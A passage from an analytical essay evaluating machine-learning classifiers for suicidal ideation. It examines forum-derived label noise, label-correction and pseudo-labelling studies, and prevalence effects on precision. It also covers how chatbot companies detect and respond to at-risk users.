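In forum data, the error rates depend on the text. Suppose a dataset compares r/SuicideWatch with r/depression and includes a post by a worried friend and a despairing post that only hints at suicide. The rates in this table are invented, except for the last row, which follows from the others.

| | Worried friend's post | Despairing post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it expresses the writer's own ideation, η(x) | 5% | 60% |
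| Chance of a positive label if it doesn't, ρ0(x) | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of a negative label if it does, ρ1(x) | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of a positive forum label | 95% | 46% |

A classifier that had learned these forum labels perfectly would rank the worried friend far above the despairing writer. More posts from the same two forums would make its estimates of 95% and 46% more precise but would not correct the ranking. ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) add up to less than 1 in each column, so meeting that condition does not guarantee a correct ranking when the rates differ between texts.

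Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking is preserved under some further conditions. The main one is that errors become rarer as the right answer becomes clearer. They consider this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. The forum rule doesn't fit this pattern, because it mislabels the worried friend's post almost every time, though most readers would find that post easy to label.

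In principle, a researcher could still correct the errors by estimating a separate error rate for each kind of post, such as recovery stories or posts by worried friends or bereaved relatives. But people would have to read and label a sample of each kind to produce those estimates, and the researcher could then train a classifier directly on their labels.

An experiment with news articles shows how much the pattern of errors can matter. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a language model widely used to classify text, on labels with random errors and on labels with errors made by a rule. When they replaced 70% of the labels on English news articles at random, accuracy fell by only about 10%. There were four topics, so the right topic was still the most common label for each kind of article. The rule labelled news in Hausa, for instance by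 assigning the topic "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. Half of its labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 35% compared with training on correct labels.

Methods designed to handle noise improved the results on rule-labelled news by less than 1.5%. Zhu's team found a likely reason: BERT fitted random errors more slowly than correct labels, which made those errors easy to pick out, but it fitted the rule's errors about as fast as correct labels. The rule-labelled datasets were small, and a larger share of their labels was wrong than readers have found in r/SuicideWatch, so the size of the effect may differ there. The explanation probably still applies, because posts by worried friends resemble each other, just as articles naming African countries do.

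### Correcting labels without human readers

In *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction*, Haque, Reddi and Giallanza (2021) tried to correct the forum labels in SDCNL, their dataset of posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression. A language model turned each post into a long list of numbers, a second program shortened the list, and a third grouped similar posts into two clusters. The cluster's label replaced a post's forum label only if the third program was more than 90% confident about the post's cluster.

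This procedure does not direct the programs towards suicidal ideation. The clusters would separate posts with ideation from the rest only if ideation were the main difference between the posts. They could just as easily separate long posts from short ones, or posts about family problems from posts about problems at work.

Haque and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on the C-SSRS Reddit set, treating the existing labels as correct and changing 10% to 40% of them at random. The method reversed more than half of these changes, with a false-correction rate below 10%. In another test, they changed 20% of the C-SSRS training labels. Four classifiers trained on the altered labels were 49% to 58% accurate on unaltered test labels, and the method raised this to between 68% and 71%. These gains were measured against human labels, but the errors were introduced at random, unlike those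 that come from labelling posts by forum.

SDCNL had no human labels, so the team also applied the correction to its test labels. The accuracy of their best system rose from 72% to 93%. The first figure measures agreement with the forum labels and the second measures agreement with the correction method's own output, so neither shows how often the system was right about ideation. The team acknowledge that labels from a mental health professional would have been better, but argue that the results on the other two datasets justify using corrected labels.

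The published scores for SDCNL suggest that the label correction went badly wrong. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test posts had a positive label. Assuming that "suicidal" was the positive class, that share rose from about 51% before the correction to about 76% for the best system and between 82% and 86% for the other three. If readers judged SDCNL's posts as they judged those in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums*, they would call about 55% suicidal. The method therefore seems to have relabelled hundreds of r/depression posts as suicidal without good reason. The three weaker systems were about 84% accurate on the corrected labels, which is about as accurate as a program that called every post suicidal would have been.

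### Borrowing labels from related forums

Other researchers start with human labels and add pseudo-labels, which are guesses that a program then trains on as if they were real. In *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment*, Yang, Zhang and Muresan (2021) started with the crowd-rated users from the CLPsych 2019 competition. Few of these users were at low or moderate risk, so the team added users from two related forums. After checking a sample by hand, they labelled all the added r/Anxiety users as low risk and all the added r/depression users as moderate risk. They also tried adding users from unrelated forums. The added data always equalled 8% of the original training set.

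| Added users | Their assigned risk | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.427 |
| r/depression | Moderate | 0.498 |
| r/Anxiety | Low | 0.478 |
| r/depression and r/Anxiety | Moderate and low | 0.463 |
| Unrelated forums | Low | 0.460 |
| Unrelated forums | Crowd ratings | 0.408 |

The added labels came from a forum rule, but the scores measure agreement with human ratings, which makes this a much better test than SDCNL's. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the link between depression, anxiety and suicide. That link may explain some of the improvement, but giving users from unrelated forums an arbitrary "low" label produced nearly half the gain. Adding r/depression users, all labelled moderate, raised F1 for low risk from 0.077 to 0.273 but didn't improve it for moderate risk (0.333 to 0.327). Probably only about a dozen of the 125 test users were at low risk, so a few correct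 predictions could account for much of that increase.

The amount of r/depression data also mattered. On the users set aside for tuning, the score was highest, at 0.471, when this data equalled 8% of the training set, and fell to 0.408 when it equalled 32%. In this experiment, forum labels helped as a small supplement to human ratings but were harmful in larger amounts.

### Letting a classifier label more posts

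In self-training, a classifier learns from a few human-labelled posts, labels new posts itself, and then learns from those too. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* applied this method to the BigData Cup's 500 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled posts. Self-training usually keeps only the labels the classifier is most confident about, but here almost all of those belonged to the most common category. The researchers therefore kept the most confident quarter of the labels in each category, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

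They did all this five times, holding back a different part of the labelled data each time, and took a majority vote. The labels from the five runs differed for 444 of the 1,500 posts. Two people checked these posts and found the majority label was right for 287 (65%).

| Training data | Macro F1 | F1 for "Attempt" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human-labelled posts | 0.599 | 0.467 |
| The same, plus 1,500 pseudo-labelled posts | 0.701 | 0.589 |
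| The same, with the 444 disputed labels checked | 0.745 | 0.720 |

The researchers calculated these scores only on human-labelled posts, and they describe all the posts as coming from r/SuicideWatch. If so, recognising the forum couldn't have helped the classifier, so it must have learned some differences between posts within the forum.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each human-labelled post was used to train four of the five classifiers that voted on the pseudo-labels, so information about the test posts could have leaked into the final training data. The "Attempt" category had only 41 labelled posts, about eight in each test. On 100 new posts, the system reached a weighted F1 of 0.746, but the paper gives no score on those posts for a classifier trained without pseudo-labels.

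### Language models as annotators

Another entry in the competition, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media*, used a language model to label the unlabelled posts. The researchers gave Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, six worked examples and had it answer three questions about each post: whether the writer expressed suicidal thoughts of their own, had a plan or self-harmed, and had attempted suicide before. They categorised each post by the most serious question answered "yes".

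The model agreed with the human labels on 77.4% of the 500 labelled posts. Two other models, which the team had trained on human labels, were 74.9% and 69.6% accurate. All three gave the same answer for 64.6% of the posts, and that answer was right 88.5% of the time. The team therefore kept only the 902 of the 1,500 unlabelled posts on which all three agreed. If their accuracy was the same on those posts, about 104 of the labels would be wrong.

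Requiring agreement probably also favoured easier posts. "Indicator" made up 26% of the human labels but 46% of the new ones, while "Attempt" fell from 8% to 4%. Adding the new labels raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 74.9% to about 77%, a gain no larger than the usual variation between its test runs. The final system, which combined several models, had a weighted F1 of 0.770 on one set of 100 new posts and 0.731 on another.

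However, a better model would still be answering the same questions. The first question covered past as well as current suicidal thoughts, so a writer in one worked example is labelled as having ideation because of events four years earlier. The team noticed that the model was labelling people who had recovered as "Attempt", so they added a question about whether the writer had moved on and changed the label to "Ideation" if the answer was yes. They had also tried "Indicator", which would be closer to a label for current ideation, but it gave worse results against the competition's human labels, so matching those labels made the system a worse measure of current ideation.

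Dzafic and colleagues gave language models a narrower role in their Turkish dataset of 7,874 posts. Two researchers labelled every post as "Positive" (suicidal ideation), "Mixed" (ideation combined with discouraging others from suicide), "Negative" (opposed to suicide) or "Other". They chose the same label for only 54% of the posts, but agreed on whether ideation was present for 83%. When they disagreed only about the exact label, a label became final if ChatGPT or Gemini chose the same one as either researcher. A human expert decided the 1,335 posts where they disagreed about whether ideation was present.

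This division of labour is sensible because no language model could decide whether a post counted as suicidal. But Dzafic's team had no outside judgment to check the finished labels against. They ran four emotion and sentiment classifiers on the posts, found that the results barely differed between suicidal and non-suicidal posts, and attributed this to the classifiers. The team may well be right, but the test doesn't show that the labels are correct.

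A model can also help choose which posts experts label. For *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) collected 43,244 Korean posts and used OpenAI's GPT models to sort them provisionally, so that the sample for annotation would include enough posts from rare categories. Two medical experts then labelled the selected posts without seeing the model's labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.77 after the second of three rounds, and the finished set has 452 posts. Its categories describe how harmful a post could be to readers, so the set can't be used to check labels for the writer's suicidal ideation.

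The same method would suit forum labels. A model could search r/SuicideWatch for posts that seem to be about someone else, and r/depression for posts that seem suicidal, and experts could label both groups without knowing which forum each post came from. They would also need to read a random sample, since a search only finds the kinds of error the model can detect.

### Writing the missing posts

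Synthetic posts address gaps in the data more than wrong labels. *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2025), which predates *Beyond Accuracy*, listed 23 risk factors from 51 psychological studies and searched for them in three Reddit datasets. It found no suicidal posts about immigration, bereavement or the stigma that sexual minorities face. The search used only a few seed words for each topic, so it could have missed some posts, but a classifier trained on this data would still see few examples of these problems.

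The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write suicidal and non-suicidal posts covering all 23 factors. Two expert annotators checked the model's labels and changed about 10% of them. The team then trained ALBERT on the synthetic posts together with 30% of the UMD set, and compared it with a version trained on UMD data alone.

| Test posts | Measure | UMD data only | Synthetic posts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
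| UMD set | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| UMD set | F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic posts | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic posts | F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Human readers labelled the UMD test set, with moderate and severe risk counted as suicidal. The test set was 20% of 490 users, or about 98 people, so the rise in accuracy from 0.87 to 0.88 means roughly one more person was classified correctly. F1 rose more, from 0.87 to 0.91, but the 0.87 comes from the team's previous work, and they may have calculated it differently. Even so, the combined version did at least as well with posts from only about 147 real users.

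The much larger gain on synthetic posts may again be partly due to the classifier having learned how language models write. To find out whether it now recognises suicidal ideation in immigrants or bereaved people, researchers would need to test it on real posts from these groups, labelled by human readers.

### What more labels can't fix

Adding more forum posts reduces random errors. Human labels can also correct systematic errors, provided that the annotators read enough posts by worried friends, recovery stories and suicidal posts from other forums. Neither method helps if the label measures something other than what the classifier's user wants to know. Forum labels have this problem when the user wants to identify suicidal ideation.

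Human labels can have the same problem. A classifier trained on a million reliable risk ratings would still predict risk ratings. One trained on the BigData Cup categories would still rank a past attempt as more serious than current thoughts.

### Forum data as a starting point

Dzafic and colleagues would still use forum data for pre-training, an early stage in which a language model can learn by predicting missing words in posts. This doesn't require labels, so wrong ones can't affect what the model learns. Researchers then tune the model on some expert labels and test it on others.

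The argument is reasonable, but the one direct test among these studies found little benefit. Yang and colleagues gave BERT extra pre-training on 138,057 posts before training it on the crowd ratings, and macro F1 rose only from 0.427 to 0.432. They suggest the collection was too small. They describe it as r/SuicideWatch posts, but it came from 621 users, an average of 222 posts each, so most of it was probably from other forums. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a large collection from r/SuicideWatch could help.

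A second option is to train on the forum labels first and then on expert labels, so that the second stage can correct errors from the first. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared this sequence with more elaborate methods for learning from weak labels, on a range of language tasks. The elaborate methods barely beat it. Without correctly labelled examples for tuning, they did no better than the weak labels themselves. In almost all cases, they also did worse than training only on the correctly labelled examples that other researchers had set aside for tuning.

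Someone with a few hundred expert-labelled posts should first train a model on those alone. They could then compare it with two versions that train on forum posts before the expert-labelled ones, one ignoring the forum labels and the other using them. They would need to test all three on the same separate set of expert-labelled posts, including many where the expert and forum labels disagree.

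## Using these classifiers outside the forum

Software that detects suicidal ideation could be useful in at least three settings. Moderators or clinicians could use it to rank people who post in a crisis forum, so that those in most danger get a reply first. A health service or social media company could use it to screen ordinary posts for people nobody is worried about yet. Chatbot companies, which already monitor conversations with their products, could use it to check those conversations. Suicidal ideation is common in a crisis forum but rare in the other two settings, and that rarity alone can make most of an accurate classifier's flags wrong.

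### Prevalence and the value of a flag

Prevalence is the share of texts that express ideation. A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on prevalence as well as on its sensitivity (recall) and its specificity, which is the share of texts without ideation that it leaves unflagged. Medical researchers call precision the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

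The table applies this formula to 100,000 texts and a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Texts that express ideation | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The error rates are the same in every row. The first row represents balanced datasets such as SDD, where the classifier's F1 would be 0.95. F1 would fall to 0.28 at 1% prevalence and to 0.04 at 0.1%. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it wouldn't show this drop.

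Only about one Reddit post in 1,800 came from r/SuicideWatch in April 2019. A classifier with the same error rates, used to find that month's posts from the forum, would have flagged about 9,500 of them along with roughly 915,000 posts from elsewhere. Some of the posts from elsewhere would have expressed suicidal ideation, but there would have been too many for anyone to read.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the classifier flags a text. Suppose this increases specificity to 99.9% and lowers sensitivity to 60%. At 0.1% prevalence, 38% of flags would then be correct, but the classifier would miss 40% of the texts with ideation. To show that specificity is at least 99.9%, researchers would need about 3,000 texts without ideation and no false alarms among them. SDD has more than enough "non-suicide" posts for that, but they all come from r/teenagers. Specificity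 could be much lower on chatbot conversations, which include crime fiction, nursing coursework and questions from bereaved relatives.

### Ranking people in a crisis forum

A yes-or-no flag adds little in r/SuicideWatch, where human readers find ideation in most posts. Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020) argue in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment* that programs that identify more people at risk will put more strain on understaffed mental health services. They therefore want programs to help clinicians decide whom to assess first.

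Their method of scoring a ranking imagines a clinician working down a list of people with limited time. The clinician reads a short summary of each person and may then read that person's posts. Finding someone at high risk adds to the score, but the addition shrinks with the time *t* taken to reach them:

weight = 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the time by which half of clinicians would have stopped. If *h* were 30 minutes (an invented figure), someone the clinician reached after an hour would count a quarter as much as someone at the top of the list.

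The three researchers prove that the best list puts everyone at high risk first, ordered by how quickly a clinician can assess them. Clinicians using this order find the most people in the time available, but a person who has written a great deal waits longer than someone in equal danger who wrote two lines. To shorten the reading, the researchers' program also ranks each person's posts. One user at severe risk had written 1,326 posts, and experts had picked out only two as evidence. The reading speeds in the calculation came from studies of people searching for documents, so clinicians' real times may differ.

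Forum labels are of little use for ranking r/SuicideWatch posters by urgency, because all the posters have the same label. A classifier trained on these labels is given no examples of one poster needing help more urgently than another, so it would tend to put the most typical posts first. Ranking requires graded human ratings. In their 2018 study, Shing and colleagues trained a program on crowd ratings of 620 users and tested it on the 245 users whom experts had rated. It reached a macro F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the crowd's own ratings of those 245 users. The program therefore did almost as well as the crowd whose ratings it was trained on, and better ratings might have helped more than a better program.

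### Screening ordinary posts

The 2018 study also included a screening experiment to identify future r/SuicideWatch posters from what they had written elsewhere. For each positive user, the program received posts from the last one, two, five or seven days before the person's first r/SuicideWatch post, excluding anything from mental health forums. The control users had never posted in r/SuicideWatch or any other mental health forum, and the period for each of them ended at a randomly chosen post.

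F1 was 0.65 or 0.66 for all four periods. Shing's team wanted to know whether signs of suicidality weaken further from the first r/SuicideWatch post, but the experiment couldn't easily show this because the seven-day period also includes the posts from the last day. The test sets were nearly balanced, with 524 positive and 457 negative cases for the longest period. The program's average recall over the two classes was 0.66. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 66%, then at 1% prevalence it would flag about a third of all users, and 2% of those flags would be correct.

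Shing and colleagues acknowledged that treating every r/SuicideWatch poster as positive was noisy. They planned to count only people at moderate or severe risk in later work, which would have excluded about a third of the users their experts rated. They also define the positive group as the 865 users with crowd ratings, but list 5,287 positive cases for the seven-day period. They may have used all 11,129 posters instead, in which case nobody had rated most of the positive users.

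In October 2025, *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* reported much higher scores on a similar task. The researchers tried to distinguish 500 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch from 500 controls, using material from before the first r/SuicideWatch post. They also used posts by each person's ten closest contacts, whom they identified from a network of who had commented on whose posts.

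| What the program received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The person's own posts | 0.84 |
| The person's own posts and comments | 0.78 |
| Only posts by the person's closest contacts | 0.82 |
| The person's own posts and the contacts' posts | 0.90 |
| All of these, plus other people's comments | 0.64 |

These scores come from balanced data as well. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, 8% of flags would be correct at 1% prevalence.

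The choice of controls is a more serious problem, because none of them had ever taken part in a mental health forum. The controls therefore left out the people who would be hardest to classify on Reddit as a whole, those who discuss depression or anxiety but never post in r/SuicideWatch. A program could do well just by recognising an interest in mental health. The researchers also kept everything the 500 posters had written before their first r/SuicideWatch post, including any posts in mental health forums, which Shing's team had removed.

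The contacts' posts could reveal the same information. Mental health and life struggles made up 24% of the topics in posts by the r/SuicideWatch posters' contacts, compared with 12% for the controls' contacts. The shares in people's own posts were much closer, at 16% and 14%. The researchers argue that the contacts of people with implicit ideation share their struggles. They also argue that the method of choosing contacts didn't create the difference, because the difference didn't appear among controls. But someone who comments in r/depression will tend to have contacts who post there, and the researchers had excluded all such people from the control group. They also didn't filter the contacts' posts by subject, so some may have come from r/SuicideWatch.

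The two psychologists found that 87% of the 150 r/SuicideWatch posters they reviewed had made no explicit statements in their earlier posts, which is evidence that the program wasn't simply detecting such statements. However, they reviewed only people who went on to post in the forum. A blind review of both groups mixed together would have shown whether an expert could tell them apart. The data also covered only April 2019, so unless the researchers looked further back, someone who had posted in r/SuicideWatch in March could count as a first-time poster in April.

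*Reading Between the Signs* tested prediction on a realistic mixture of users from a Dutch help forum for adolescents. Its labels came from the content of users' posts rather than from forum membership. A classifier trained on posts that annotators had labelled was applied to the whole forum, and it found posts expressing suicidal ideation or behaviour by 284 users and none by the other 7,256. A second program, EARLY-SIB, tried to predict from users' earlier activity which of them would write such a post.

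EARLY-SIB found 71% of these users, but only 10% of its flags were correct, because such users were rare. Its balanced accuracy of 0.73 implies a specificity of about 75%, so it would flag roughly 200 of the 284 users and 1,800 of the others. With the same error rates on a balanced test set, its precision would have been 74%. A flagged user still has a 10% chance of writing such a post, compared with 4% for users overall. Prevalence would probably be lower on a general social media site than on a forum where young people go for help.

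### Monitoring conversations with chatbots

The largest published figures on suicidal thinking in chatbot conversations come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. From these data, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week. The 0.15% figure excludes people who mention suicidal thoughts without a plan or intent, so it probably understates how many users express ideation.

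At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would flag about one message in twenty, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says that useful recall requires accepting some false positives. Detection errors also affect the prevalence estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

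OpenAI describes in general terms how it develops these safeguards. It writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad responses, has outside mental health experts review its definitions, and uses the guides to train and test its models. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the models' responses or gave advice. In an automated test on a difficult set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses counted as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians rating responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These figures all concern the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI doesn't give the precision or recall of its detector.

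Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in December 2025 that a small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When the model flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a helpline or other support. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes its classifiers as Claude models that it has instructed or fine-tuned for the task. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures also measure the chatbot's replies. In a separate protocol, Anthropic says that it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but it gives no results.

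Neither company identifies the labelled examples used to train its detector, so their descriptions give no evidence that either product was trained on posts from r/SuicideWatch or on any forum-labelled dataset.

The protocol also shows why the right label depends on what a flag is for. Anthropic's system is meant to detect users who want advice on helping someone else, because a helpline may be useful to them too. A worried friend's message should therefore trigger the helpline banner, although it would be a false positive for a detector of the writer's own ideation. r/SuicideWatch invites both people who are suicidal and people worried about someone else, so forum membership might be a better label for showing the banner than for detecting ideation. It would still be a poor label for a system that contacts a user's family.

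### Detecting severity

Companies respond to suicidal conversations in different ways, and a company that wants to match its response to the danger needs to know how severe the danger is. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that it says follows safety guidelines more consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that can connect a user in crisis with a person they trust.

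In September 2026, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether existing tools could judge severity. They compared the tools' output with their psychiatrist's ratings of 516 r/SuicideWatch posts on four levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool scores self-harm content but does not assign severity levels, so the researchers chose the cut-offs between levels themselves. They also gave several language models a prompt that defined each level in clinical terms.

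The table includes macro F1 over the four levels and F1 for finding high-risk posts, meaning Behavior or Attempt. The last row is calculated from the number of posts at each level.

| Method | Macro F1, four levels | F1 for high-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool, best version | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the clinical prompt | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Claude Fable 5 with the clinical prompt | 0.520 | 0.773 |
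| GPT-5.5 with the clinical prompt | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Word frequencies and logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| Rating every post "Attempt" | 0.146 | 0.787 |

The moderation tool rated too many posts at the highest level, Attempt, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the tool separates high-risk from low-risk posts well but measures severity poorly. The results support the second claim better than the first. Because 65% of the posts were high-risk, a program that labelled every post high-risk would score 0.787, not far below the tool's 0.860.

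Claude Haiku 4.5's lead is also hard to interpret. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt and assigned the ratings, though the prompt came before the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore partly measures how closely a prompt matches a rubric by the same author. They also point out that the comparison changes both the system and the instructions, so it can't show that the clinical wording caused the improvement. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 to 0.435. Every method had trouble with the Ideation level, where the best F1 was 0.324.

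These scores don't measure how often the tools would raise false alarms in ordinary conversations, because every post came from r/SuicideWatch. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their data to estimate the number of alerts or the precision a company should expect. They also tested 405 single sentences written by clinicians, some unrelated to self-harm. The moderation tool's F1 for high-risk statements fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, mainly because the tool rated lower-risk sentences too severely.

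Since 1 January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. Operators must also report to the state annually from July 2027. A company could meet a demand for high accuracy with a score from a balanced forum dataset, but that score would be weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the company's own users.

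### From detection to a response

Detecting suicidal ideation helps only if a useful response follows. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight language models responded to 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch and to two other collections of social media posts about self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions: with no help, with labels describing the post, with response instructions developed by clinicians, and with both. For the Reddit posts, a classifier supplied the labels, which named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden.

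Another language model checked each answer against a list of 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information about where to find help. With neither the labels nor the clinicians' instructions, between 18% and 64% of the answers to Reddit posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. Adding only the labels significantly increased this share for four of the eight models and significantly reduced it for none. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 39% to 57%. The labels made some models less likely to refuse to engage, but several of these then gave inaccurate advice. Adding both the labels and the instructions reduced the share of faulty answers to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

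This is good evidence that a model needs guidance on how to respond as well as information about what it is responding to. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, by Nix (2026), describes other research that found a similar gap, with chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. However, a language model judged the answers in Goel's study, and nobody asked people in crisis whether they found the answers helpful.

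Like forum labels, the study treated the r/SuicideWatch posts as disclosures of suicidal ideation, and the condition with both kinds of help applied crisis-level instructions to all of them. At the rates readers found in earlier checks, about 200 to 300 of the 1,504 posts would express no ideation by the writer. The results don't show how a worried parent would react to a reply that treated them as suicidal.

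### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case can mean that nobody offers help to someone who might have accepted it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. When someone tells only a chatbot, as she did, no friend or clinician can make up for a missed signal. Her case alone can't show that a better detector would have saved her.

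False alarms also do harm. Krishnan and colleagues mention involuntary psychiatric evaluation, unnecessary contact with emergency services, and the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk. Any of these could discourage someone from seeking help later. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may also start to overlook people who are at risk. Even a correct flag can do harm. In the Tampa Bay Times' *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*, two professors who train therapists write that when a chatbot offers someone a crisis-line link, the person may feel handed off and abandoned.

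The researchers behind *Reading Between the Signs* argue that missing a case costs much more than checking a false positive. This is reasonable if the check is a brief look by a trained person. A simple rule makes the condition explicit. If a correct flag does an amount of good *B* and a false alarm does an amount of harm *C*, flagging is worthwhile on average when

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

At 0.1% prevalence, the classifier in the first table raises about 53 false alarms for every correct flag, so any response to its flags would have to help one person enough to outweigh the harm of 53 mistakes. A discreet banner with a helpline number could plausibly meet that standard, but sending the police to someone's home would not.

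Human review can make stronger responses possible, but reviewers would have to read 5,090 flagged texts out of every 100,000 at that prevalence. If they also had 95% sensitivity and specificity, and their errors were independent of the classifier's, they would confirm about 90 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 27% of the confirmed flags would be correct. Independent errors are unlikely when a post by a bereaved parent or a recovered person contains the same words as a post by someone in danger. A classifier trained on forum labels would probably send reviewers many posts by bereaved or recovered people, because such posts are labelled suicidal in its training data.
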